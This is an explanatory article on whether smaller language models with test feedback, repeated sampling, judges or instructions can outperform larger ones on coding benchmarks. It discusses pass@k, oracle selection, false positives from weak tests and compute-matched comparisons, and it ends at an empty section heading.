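# Can a smaller language model with good feedback and instructions outperform a much larger one on coding tasks?

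## Model size, feedback and instructions: the terms of the question

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If its training text included enough source code, it can write programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Bigger models generally write better programs but cost more to run. Unlike most text, code can be run on a computer to check, often within seconds, whether it works. Test results and error messages can therefore help a model as it writes code, as can written instructions and tools. Researchers have tried to measure how far such help can make up for a model's smaller size.

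### Size and what it costs

Model size usually means parameter count, the number of learned weights. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tested models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters on short Python exercises and found that each tenfold increase in size brought a roughly constant gain. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found the same trend in Codex, a family of models they trained on public code at OpenAI. The 300-million-parameter Codex solved 13.2% of their test problems on the first try, and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%.

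Training data mattered as well. GPT-Neo, a general model with 2.7 billion parameters and some code in its training text, did about as well on the same problems as a Codex model about one-thirtieth its size, with 85 million parameters. Neither model received feedback. So when a small model beats a large one from another family, the reason may be better training rather than feedback.

"Small" has no fixed meaning either. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) call a model small if it runs on a consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2026 means fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The large model in their study, GLM-5.2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, or weights. Its layers hold many alternative blocks of weights (the "experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 40 billion parameters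 for any one token, called its active parameters. A dense model, such as the 9-billion-parameter ones in the same study, uses all its weights for every token.

For each token, a model uses each active weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a dense model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) reports that Code Llama, a family of coding models from Meta, uses 1.69 trillion operations for an input of 128 tokens in its 7-billion version and 17.60 trillion in its 70-billion version. Running time grew faster than the number of operations. On the same eight processors, the 7-billion model took 395 seconds to generate a batch of about a thousand outputs, while the 70-billion model took 5,605 seconds. Larger models also need more memory close to the processor to hold their weights. A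 13-billion model fits on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, but a 70-billion model does not. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but little memory, since the next token may require any of its experts.

### Checking, choosing and repairing programs

Suppose a model has to write `is_leap(year)`, a Python function that returns True for leap years, and it writes `return year % 4 == 0`, which is true for every year divisible by four.

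A verifier is anything that checks whether a program is correct, such as unit tests, a compiler, a proof checker or another model. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. If `is_leap` returns True for both 2024 and 1900, it passes the test `is_leap(2024) == True` but is still wrong, because 1900 was not a leap year. When a verifier accepts a wrong program like this, the result is called a false positive. A benchmark would include the 1900 case in its hidden tests, which decide the score and which the model should not see.

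If the model tries ten times and only one attempt includes the rule about century years, the problem still counts towards the model's coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, whether or not anyone can tell which attempt it was. Selection means choosing one attempt to submit. With only the 2024 test, all ten attempts look equally good, and a random pick is right one time in ten. Someone who could run the hidden tests would find the correct attempt. Researchers call this oracle selection, and it sets the upper limit on what selection can achieve.

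Most papers report coverage as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Coverage can be much higher than the success rate when one attempt must be chosen without using the tests. Chen and colleagues tested an improved 12-billion-parameter Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When they drew 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one of those attempts without using the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the success rate was 44.5%.

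In a repair loop, the model writes code, the computer runs it against tests, and the results go back to the model for another try. Suppose the model writes a leap-year function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. If the tests include 1900, the model receives a line such as "is_leap(1900): expected False, got True" and can add the missing rule for century years. If the tests include only 2024, the function passes and the loop stops with the bug still in the program.

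The harness is the software around the model: it builds the prompt, provides the tools, runs the commands and determines when the work is done. For `is_leap`, twenty lines of Python would do. They would send the description to the model, save the reply to a file, run the tests, return any error message and stop after five rounds. Harnesses for real projects are much bigger. In a survey of the subject, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness and divide the harness into six parts, which cover

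- the observations that reach the model,
- the material that enters its prompt,
- the loop of steps,
- the actions open to the model,
- the stored state, and
- the checks on the work.

They argue that success on long tasks should be attributed to the model and harness together. If they are right, a leaderboard score listed under a model's name is partly a measure of the harness used with it.

### How help reaches the model

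Feedback can be used to filter finished attempts. The model writes several programs, and those that fail the tests are discarded without the results being returned to the model. This method can work even if only one of the programs is correct, but it relies heavily on the tests to reject the others.

Feedback can also be text that the model reads before its next attempt. In the self-repair task of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the model receives the problem, its own wrong program and either the error message or a test case that the program fails, and then writes a corrected version. People can also write the feedback. When Austin and colleagues let people give a model short hints in English, the success rate rose from 30% to 65% over four turns of dialogue, though some of that gain came from the people, who could see what was wrong. Text helps only a model that can use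 it, and this ability may grow with size. Jain and colleagues found that the gap between openly available models and closed commercial ones was wider on self-repair than on writing code from scratch. This hints at an effect of size but cannot establish one, since most makers of closed models do not publish parameter counts.

The remaining way to help a model is to train it. In reinforcement learning from test results, a model attempts many exercises, tests grade the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make passing attempts more likely. A model that has failed often enough on century years starts to write the full leap-year rule on the first try. The help is already in the weights when someone uses the model, so a single attempt takes no more computation than it did before training.

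Instructions and tools are separate aids. An instruction, such as "a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400", reaches the model before it starts and does not depend on anything the model has written. Instructions vary widely in how much they reveal. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds to each task a list of requirements based on the unit tests and, where relevant, the names of the classes and functions the tests expect. This is meant to stop the tests from failing correct programs that use other names, but the list also reveals part of what the hidden tests check.

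A tool lets the model do something besides write text, such as search files or run a command. With a Python interpreter, the model could produce its own feedback by comparing its `is_leap` with Python's calendar module for every year from 1800 to 2100, though it would have to come up with that check itself.

### The benchmarks

HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, consists of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The prompt gives a function's name and a short description, often with examples. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 beginner exercises with three tests each. The prompt includes all three tests used for scoring, so the original MBPP has no hidden tests.

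APPS is a harder benchmark, introduced by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. It has 10,000 problems from programming websites, sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. Half of the problems are for testing, and these have 21.2 tests each on average, though some have only two. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so that researchers can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. The 2024 version had 511 problems with about 17 tests each. Jain and colleagues found that several models scored much lower on problems newer than their training data, a sign that the training data had included the older problems.

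*SWE-bench* (2023) replaced exercises with 2,294 problems from real software, taken from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a whole codebase and a report of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code. Some hidden tests fail before the change and must pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers had reviewed, but it has since stopped using the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, 59.4% of which had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

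Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, 731 of them public. It requires larger changes, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. The best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks fail correct programs and others pass incomplete ones, so a lead of a few points on Pro is weak evidence of better coding ability.

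In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line, where it might compile a program, configure a server or train a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. By September, the top score on that version was 87.4%, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The Terminal-Bench team has also built a harder version 3.0, on which the best models initially scored about 34%, and has already replaced it with version 4.0. Studies of small models often use version 2.1 together with OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 easier terminal tasks.

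### What "outperform" can mean

A small model can outperform a large one in three senses, and the answer can differ between them.

One possible comparison gives the small model help that the large one lacks. This comparison matters to someone who already has tests and wants to know whether a cheap model is good enough. The help can also come from training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 1.12% of the APPS test problems, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, solved 0.06%. GPT-Neo had trained on the APPS training problems, whereas GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt.

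A comparison can instead give both models the same help, which shows how much size still contributes. Suvarna and colleagues report results for both kinds of comparison on TBLite. Tmax-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work, succeeded on 84.0% of the tasks in at least one of its 32 attempts, while the larger GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% with a single attempt. When GLM-5.2 also had 32 attempts at each task, it succeeded on 92.0%.

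Even the small model's win has two caveats. Tmax-9B's 84.0% is coverage over 32 attempts, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful one. GLM-5.2's 72.8% depends on the set-up. In a separate set of three trials, GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7% with the same harness and 84.2% with a different one, which is level with Tmax-9B's coverage.

The comparison could instead give both models the same budget of compute, time or money, which each could use differently. If all attempts are equally long, 32 attempts by a dense 9-billion-parameter model such as Tmax-9B take about seven times as much arithmetic as one attempt by a model with 40 billion active parameters. With equal arithmetic, Tmax-9B could make about four attempts.

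A smaller model can also do better than a larger one when both have the same budget of computation or time. Hassid and colleagues let the smaller Code Llama models make as many attempts as fit within the larger models' budget. On HumanEval and MBPP, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beat the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models at every budget, as long as unit tests were available to select the best attempt. They found that one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model uses as much computation as ten by the 7-billion-parameter model, and as much time as fourteen.

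## Many attempts by a small model against one by a large model

People with spare computing power usually use it to run a bigger model once, but they could instead run a small model many times. In 2024, Hassid and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same amount of computing power and the four sizes of Code Llama: 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B, 34B and 70B). Newer models now outperform Code Llama, but researchers still use the method, and the objections to it still apply.

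### Counting attempts and matching budgets

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to let a model make ten attempts at each problem and see whether any of them passes. This gives a noisy answer, because one lucky attempt can decide a whole problem. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the number c that pass. For each problem, they then calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one that passes:

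$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. Suppose 2 out of 10 attempts pass and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts and 56 ways to choose three failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging these estimates over all problems gives pass@k.

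Pass@k takes no account of cost, so ten attempts by a 7B model count the same as ten by a 70B model. Hassid and colleagues replaced k with a budget f, which they measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a model's arithmetic):

$$\text{pass}_{\text{flops}}@f = \text{pass@}k, \quad \text{where } k \text{ is the largest number of attempts that costs at most } f$$

They defined a second version in the same way for running time. One attempt by the 70B model takes 10.41 times as much arithmetic as one by the 7B model, and 14.19 times as much running time. The 13B model can make five attempts with the same arithmetic as one 70B attempt, or eight in the same running time.

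### Code Llama on easy and hard problems

The table gives the percentage of problems that at least one attempt solved. The first row shows how much computation the attempts used, as a multiple of one attempt by the 7B model.

| | 70B, 1 attempt | 13B, 4 attempts | 7B, 4 attempts | 7B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10.4 | 7.8 | 4 | 16 |
| HumanEval | 46.7 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 68.7 |
| MBPP | 57.3 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 71.6 |
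| APPS, introductory | 22.6 | 23.1 | 12.1 | 23.0 |
| APPS, interview | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| APPS, competition | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Four attempts by the 13B model used three-quarters as much compute as one by the 70B model and solved more problems in every row. The 7B model needed four attempts to beat the 70B model on HumanEval and tie it on MBPP.

On those two benchmarks, Hassid and colleagues found that the small models scored 5 to 15 points higher at small compute budgets, up to the equivalent of about three attempts by the 70B model. At large budgets, all the models solved nearly every problem and the gap closed. On HumanEval, the 7B model reached 95.0% with 500 attempts, while the 70B model reached 94.4% with 64 attempts, which took more compute than the 7B model's 500.

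Random sampling could account for some of this lead. Hassid and colleagues had the models choose tokens partly at random to get varied attempts, which tends to make any single attempt worse. So they also let the large models answer once by greedy decoding, in which a model takes the most probable token at every step. Several attempts by a smaller model still did as well or better. The newer Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP.

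The two small models performed differently on APPS, where the 13B model was the best or close to it at almost every budget. On the competition problems, which are the hardest, Hassid and colleagues reported that it beat the 70B model by about five points when both had the same running time, but the two were roughly level when both used the same amount of computation.

On APPS, the 7B model kept up only when the budget was no more than the computation needed for 8 of its own attempts, or the time needed for 16. It fell behind at larger budgets. On the introductory problems, it solved 44.4% with 256 attempts, while the 70B model solved 52.5% with 16 attempts, using less computation and less time. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a minimum size to solve problems of a given difficulty.

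A serious objection to all these scores is that the same tests both select the answer and score it. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, a method called oracle selection. This doesn't help the 70B model when it makes only one attempt, because there is nothing to select. A programmer who already has a complete set of tests can get the small model's full advantage, but one with only a few tests will get less of it, because some of the programs that pass will be wrong.

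### Unreliable models and incapable models

Extra attempts helped the 7B model much more on HumanEval than on APPS. To see how this can happen, suppose two small models both have a pass@1 of 15%. The first has a 15% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second has a 30% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With enough independent attempts, the first would solve nearly every problem, but the second could never solve more than half.

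If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's coverage is the share of benchmark problems it is expected to solve at least once. With ten attempts, a model that has a 15% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a coverage of 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A model that has a 30% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest will solve about 97% of the first half (1 − 0.7^10), so its coverage is about 49%.

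Suppose a large model solves 60% of the same problems with one attempt. The first small model overtakes it after six attempts, but the second never does because its coverage cannot rise above 50%.

Sampling more attempts helps only if the model sometimes solves the problem. A model that includes the rule about century years in one of every seven leap-year functions it writes will probably produce a correct one in ten attempts, but a model that never includes the rule will still fail after a thousand. A pass@1 score does not distinguish between these cases.

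On real benchmarks, a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies from problem to problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how this variation affects the average success rate. For any problem the model can solve at all, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a benchmark can improve much more slowly, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly those where each attempt has a tiny chance of success.

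Very large numbers of attempts also hide how reliable a model is. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. With enough attempts, a problem the model solves once in 5,000 tries counts as much as one it solves half the time.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that repeated attempts helped some models but not others. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share of problems that Google's Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

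### The best size depends on the task and on how costs are counted

Brown and colleagues also compared the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 at equal compute budgets. The 8B model had higher coverage at every budget on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematical word problems, and on MiniF2F, which requires formal proofs in the Lean language. On CodeContests, the 70B model was almost always the better choice. This fits the APPS results, where the smallest model fell behind on hard problems.

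The objection about tests largely doesn't apply to the MiniF2F result. Lean's proof checker can verify any proof without knowing the answer in advance, so a user could pick out a correct attempt with the same checker the benchmark uses, but few programming tasks come with a verifier that good.

For software problems, Brown and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, 300 SWE-bench problems that each require changes to only one file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests were unreliable, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Leaving those problems out gave similar results.

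Repeated sampling also cost less. With the same harness for all three models, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

This saving depends on using the hidden tests to pick a correct attempt, as the 29.6% figure assumes. A random choice among DeepSeek's five attempts would have solved about 16%, fewer than either of its rivals. The comparison is also based on price, not size. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and the makers of the other two models have not published their sizes.

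Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that counting only arithmetic can also make small models look more efficient than they are. Hassid and colleagues limited each program to 512 tokens, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. To produce each new token, a model has to read from memory the values it stored for every earlier one. As the text gets longer, this reading becomes most of the work.

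Using a smaller model reduces this memory much less than it reduces the arithmetic. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 stores 3.5 gigabytes of these values, about three times the size of the model. The 32-billion-parameter version has more than fifty times as many parameters but stores only 8 gigabytes of them.

When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted memory reads toward the inference budget, they found that the best use of extra budget for Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters was usually to switch to a larger model rather than make more attempts. Their evidence came mainly from competition mathematics, but they found the same pattern on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The smallest models remained the worse choice even when an oracle selected among their attempts.

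The 14-billion-parameter threshold dropped to 7 billion in a different family of models, whose 7B version stores unusually little per token. Sadhukhan and colleagues' calculations also assume a data-centre chip that serves many requests at once. The calculation is different for someone running one model at home, because the chip must then read all of the model's weights for a single user.

### Choosing an attempt without the scoring tests

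Often there are no tests, for instance when an editor suggests code as a programmer types. Hassid and colleagues repeated their comparison for this case, and the result reversed. They took the 7B model's 2,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and MBPP and ranked them by likelihood, the average log-probability a model assigns to each token of the program. They did this with each of the four sizes of Code Llama. Ranking is fast because a model can process all the tokens of a finished program at once, but must write a new program one token at a time.

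When the 7B model ranked its own attempts, the top one was correct more often than its greedy answer, and ranking with larger models improved the selection further. But for equal running time, a single greedy answer from a larger model consistently beat the 7B model's top-ranked attempt.

Likelihood is a weak guide to correctness because it measures how typical a program looks. A leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by four is common, so a model may well give it a higher score than the correct version. Hassid and colleagues also tried LEVER, a verifier trained to recognise correct programs. LEVER normally uses the results of running the code, and it didn't help without them.

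More attempts do not solve this problem. On the MATH word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick the right answer by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system whose attempts covered 69.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and points out that coverage results do not show how to solve more problems.

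Newer ways of choosing among attempts have restored some of the small model's advantage. In *S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 16 programs and revises each up to twice, using the few public tests that come with a contest problem. The model then writes new inputs on which the surviving programs behave differently, and uses the results of running the programs on those inputs to help it choose one. Hidden tests, kept separate from those that guide the model, determine the score.

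Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained small models to judge whether a Java program is correct, using about 19,000 programs that they had already run against tests. For each new problem, one small model wrote ten programs, and a judge with 3 billion parameters picked one without using tests.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both programs and tests for them. Training first rewarded tests that agreed with a known correct solution, then tests that also caught a particular wrong program. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the model wrote 16 programs and one test for each, and the program that passed the most tests was used as the answer.

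The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each study. All the figures are for a single submitted program.

| Study and benchmark | Small model, one attempt | Small model with help | Large model, one attempt | Large model with the same help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LiveCodeBench (7B and 32B) | 29.4 | 54.4 | 47.4 | 70.1 |
| Crupi and colleagues, Java problems (3B and 32B) | 36.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 | not tested |
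| Xu and colleagues, TACO (1.5B and 7B) | 5.6 | 20.5 | 14.4 | 35.4 |

In all three studies, the small model with help beat the large one without it. None of the studies used hidden tests to choose the answer, so the small model's win does not depend entirely on oracle selection. In the two studies that gave both models the same help, the large model scored about 15 points higher.

The small models also used more computation when they won. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 7B model could write up to 48 programs, counting revisions, against one by the 32B model. If all the programs were equally long, writing 48 with the 7B model would take about ten times as much arithmetic as writing one with the 32B model, not counting the computation needed to choose among them.

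Crupi and colleagues ran their small model and judge on a graphics card that cost about 1,000 dollars, and the 32B model on a 17,500-dollar chip. The small model and judge took 19.7 seconds per problem, while the 32B model took 6.7 seconds. In 6.7 seconds, the small pair could have produced about three programs. It solved 44.3% of the problems with two programs and 49.5% with five, so given equal time it would have had little or no lead over the 32B model, which solved 48.7%.

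The quality of the selector made a large difference. When Crupi and colleagues ranked the same 3B model's ten programs by likelihood, the score was only 39.7%, well below the 32B model. Xu and colleagues found that tests written by the untrained 1.5B model raised its score on TACO only from 5.6% to 5.8%. A model that is poor at writing programs may also be poor at checking them, because bad tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

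The attempts also have to differ from each other. Crupi and colleagues tested five families of models, and in four of them the small model with a judge scored higher than the large one, though one of those differences was not statistically significant. The exception was Google's Gemma 3, where the 4B model reached 47.2% with ten attempts and a judge, and the 27B model reached 54.3% with one attempt. The 4B model often wrote the same program again, so the judge had few distinct programs to choose from. The two models differed in more than size, since the 4B was trained on 4 trillion tokens and the 27B on 14 trillion.

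### A 2026 test from radio astronomy

In a July 2026 test of repeated sampling, *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, Chiarotto, Li and colleagues compared the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models from Alibaba. The researchers work on software for LOFAR, a European radio telescope, and want to use language models to speed up that software without spending much energy on the models themselves. The tasks came from CrossCodeEval, a general benchmark in which a model completes code that depends on other files in the same project.

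Chiarotto and colleagues compared a 7B model with a 32B model on ten groups of 150 tasks in each of two languages, Python and C#. The 32B model ran on four A100 chips and wrote one completion per task. The 7B model ran on a single A100 for the same amount of time, which was enough for seven completions in Python or six in C#, and the one with the highest likelihood became its answer. The 7B model scored higher in all ten Python groups, but the difference in C# was not statistically significant.

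This seems to contradict Hassid and colleagues, who found that choosing by likelihood was not good enough to make the small model win. But Chiarotto and colleagues scored each completion without running it, by how closely its sequences of characters matched the original code. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the 7B model's average lead in Python was about 0.04.

Code can score highly on this measure without working. If a model writes `year % 40` instead of `year % 400`, its leap-year function is wrong even though the text is almost identical to the original. Choosing the most probable of seven completions may also favour typical-looking code, which is more likely to resemble the original. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a 7B model can produce similar-looking code on a quarter of the hardware, but weak evidence that it can produce as many correct programs.

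Chiarotto and colleagues tested compiler feedback in a separate experiment on HumanEval, mostly with other models. Each model wrote a program along with tests based on the examples in the prompt. It then received any error messages and wrote a new version. Success rates rose by 3 to 4 points for most models and by 10 points for Google's CodeGemma.

Some of that gain may have come from having a second try, because the results were compared with the first attempt, not with a second attempt made without error messages. The gain was also largely unrelated to model size, across models ranging from 3 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion, so the feedback raised scores without closing the gap between small and large models. Chiarotto and colleagues expect the gains from compiler feedback and repeated sampling to add up, but they have not yet tested the two together.

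## What weak tests do to the small model's advantage

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* that weak tests limit how accurate a small model can become by making many attempts and submitting one that passes, because some incorrect solutions also pass. More attempts cannot raise this limit, which can be lower than a strong model's score with a single attempt.

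### Where the limit comes from

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being correct and a chance f of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. Suppose also that correct programs always pass. The model keeps trying until a program passes, and the user submits that program. Failed attempts cost time but don't affect what the user submits, so accuracy depends only on how many of the passing programs are correct:

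$$\text{accuracy with unlimited attempts} = \frac{p}{p+f}$$

With a budget of k attempts, the model may run out before any program passes. For the user to submit attempt number j, the j − 1 attempts before it must all fail, which has a chance of (1 − p − f)^(j − 1), and attempt j must then be correct, which has a chance of p. Adding up these chances for every attempt from 1 to k gives

$$\text{accuracy with } k \text{ attempts} = \frac{p}{p+f}\left(1-(1-p-f)^k\right)$$

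The part in large brackets is the chance that at least one program passes. It approaches 1 as k grows, so accuracy approaches p/(p + f).

The table shows the percentage of problems a small model solves with each of three sets of tests when 20% of its attempts are correct.

| | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests (f = 0) | 20.0 | 48.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
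| Good tests (f = 1%) | 20.0 | 48.3 | 86.2 | 95.2 |
| Weak tests (f = 5%) | 20.0 | 46.3 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

Suppose a large model solves 85% of the same problems with one attempt. The small model is ahead after ten attempts if it uses the good tests, but if it uses the weak ones, it never catches up. When f is above about 3.5%, the small model loses no matter how many attempts it gets.

Even with an f of 5%, one in five of the small model's programs that pass the tests is wrong. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. The tests catch 75 of the wrong ones, so 25 programs pass, including 5 wrong ones. A weak model needs stricter tests than a strong one because it writes more wrong programs for each correct one.

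The large model can use the tests too. If they also missed one in 16 of its wrong programs, repeated attempts would raise its accuracy from 85% to about 99%.

False positives lower accuracy only slightly when the model gets few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version of the formula and shows that false positives lower accuracy by at most k times f. In the table, the weak tests lower the small model's accuracy by about 2.5 points at three attempts and nearly 14 points at ten.

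### What the argument assumes

The formula describes a single problem or a set of similar problems. On a real benchmark, p and f vary between problems, which can lower the limit. Suppose p is 38% and f is 1% on half the problems, and p is 2% and f is 9% on the other half. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the limits for the two halves are 97% and 18%, so the model can solve only about 58% of the problems overall, not 80%.

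The formula also assumes that the tests never reject a correct program. If the tests rejected half of the correct programs, the chance that a program is both correct and passes would fall from 20% to 10%, and the limit would fall from 80% to 67%. This matters most for tests written by language models, because those tests often contain the wrong expected output.

The most questionable assumption is that the user has no way to choose among the passing programs. When p is 20% and f is 5%, four out of five passing programs are correct. A user who generated hundreds of attempts and chose a passing program with the most common behaviour would almost always get a correct one, so the 80% limit would no longer apply.

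Voting like this fails on problems where most of the passing programs are wrong and share the same mistake. A model that usually leaves out the century-year rule will write many leap-year functions with the same bug. If no test covers 1900, the vote will select one of those functions.

### Weak models and false positives

Stroebl and colleagues counted the wrong programs that pass by using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to find which programs passed and the extended tests to check which of those were correct. Hassid and colleagues used one set of tests for both purposes, so they could not have detected wrong programs that passed.

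Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included Code Llama, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models, and GPT-4o. The lower a model's single-attempt accuracy, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

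One false positive came from CodeGen-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list, and the model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Most of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems.

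This is strong evidence that repeated sampling has a limit on these two benchmarks, since only the weaker models were helped by tests and many of them still lost. It is weaker evidence about size, because the models come from different families and generations and GPT-4o's size is unknown. The study shows how false positives vary with accuracy, which is only loosely related to size.

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from this study and reported what looks like the opposite result. The share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

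Both results can be true because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. Suppose a strong model is correct on 85 of 100 attempts and the tests miss 31% of its 15 mistakes. About 5 wrong programs pass along with the 85 correct ones, so about 5% of the passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is correct on 10 of 100 attempts and the tests miss 1.5% of its 90 mistakes. Between one and two wrong programs pass along with the 10 correct ones, so about 12% of the passing programs are wrong.

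### When another attempt does more harm than good

Under the formula, extra attempts never lower accuracy. But a wrong program that passes its tests (a false positive) can be worse than no program, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a score of 1, each false positive a penalty of between 0 and 8, and a score of 0 if nothing passed. They then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score, ignoring how much computation the attempts used.

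The best number was often below ten. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When false positives were harmful enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

If all problems were alike, there would be no reason to stop after five attempts. Each attempt would have the same chance of gaining 1 point and the same chance of incurring the penalty for a false positive, so it would be best either to keep trying until a solution passed the tests or not to try at all.

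There is a reason to stop generating new attempts when some problems are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model to show this, using rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of problems are easy and the language model solves them on 87% of attempts, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs.

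The first attempt then has a 56% chance of being correct and an 11% chance of being a false positive. If it fails the tests, there is an 83% chance that the problem is hard. A second attempt therefore has only a 26% chance of being correct and a 19% chance of being a false positive. If that fails too, the chances for a third attempt are 15% and 21%. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

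The best number of attempts varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false positives rose slowly with more attempts, so extra attempts were worthwhile when false positives did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference between models. They also had no data on how much harm false positives do in practice, which is likely to be much greater for security software than for a throwaway script.

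### Inputs that tell two programs apart

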